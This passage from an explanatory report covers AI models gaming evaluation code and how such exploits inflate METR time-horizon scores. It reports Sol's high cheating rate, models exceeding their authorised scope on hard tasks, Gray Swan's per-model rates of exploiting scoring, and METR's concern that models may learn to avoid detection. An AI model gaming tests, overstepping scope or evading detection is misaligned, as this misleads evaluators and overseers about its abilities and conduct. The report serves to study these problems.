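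METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's ability. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, which makes the 270-hour figure implausible. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's high cheating rate could change with different wording.

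Counting exploits as successes also affects how fast models appear to improve. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), an AI-generated news article, reports that METR had earlier estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at 5.7 hours with exploits counted as failures and 13 hours with exploits counted as successes. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate roughly doubled under the standard method, which counts exploits as failures, but rose more than twentyfold when they were counted as successes. The standard estimates are too uncertain to establish even the doubling, but this is still a clear example of exploits inflating the measured gain between models as well as a single model's score.

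### Later models

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, seems to have cheated less. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports an OpenAI test of whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48.2% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

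In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI models exploited the scoring procedure in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places and that several models with downloadable weights were among the worst.

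This is the opposite of the pattern on AgentPressureBench, at least among these models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved more of TheoPhysEval's physics problems than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Gemini exploited scores about 15 times as often in Gray Swan's scenarios. Evidently, exploitation doesn't have to rise from one generation of models to the next. But the 0.8% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.4's 97% on AgentPressureBench, because the tasks, pressure and definitions differ.

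A lower cheating rate should make a capability score easier to trust, but it does not show how accurate the score is. METR warned in its report on Sol that if later models showed fewer undesirable tendencies, they might have learned to avoid detection instead of behaving better. Even a model that rarely cheats can greatly inflate its measured time horizon if it cheats on the few long tasks that determine it.

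*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. More long tasks should make the estimate less sensitive to a few results, whether or not a model cheats. In one open-ended task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judge them. Human judging removes the automatic grader and its loopholes, but it takes more staff time and the result depends on the judges. The researchers considered none of the models' evaluations useful.
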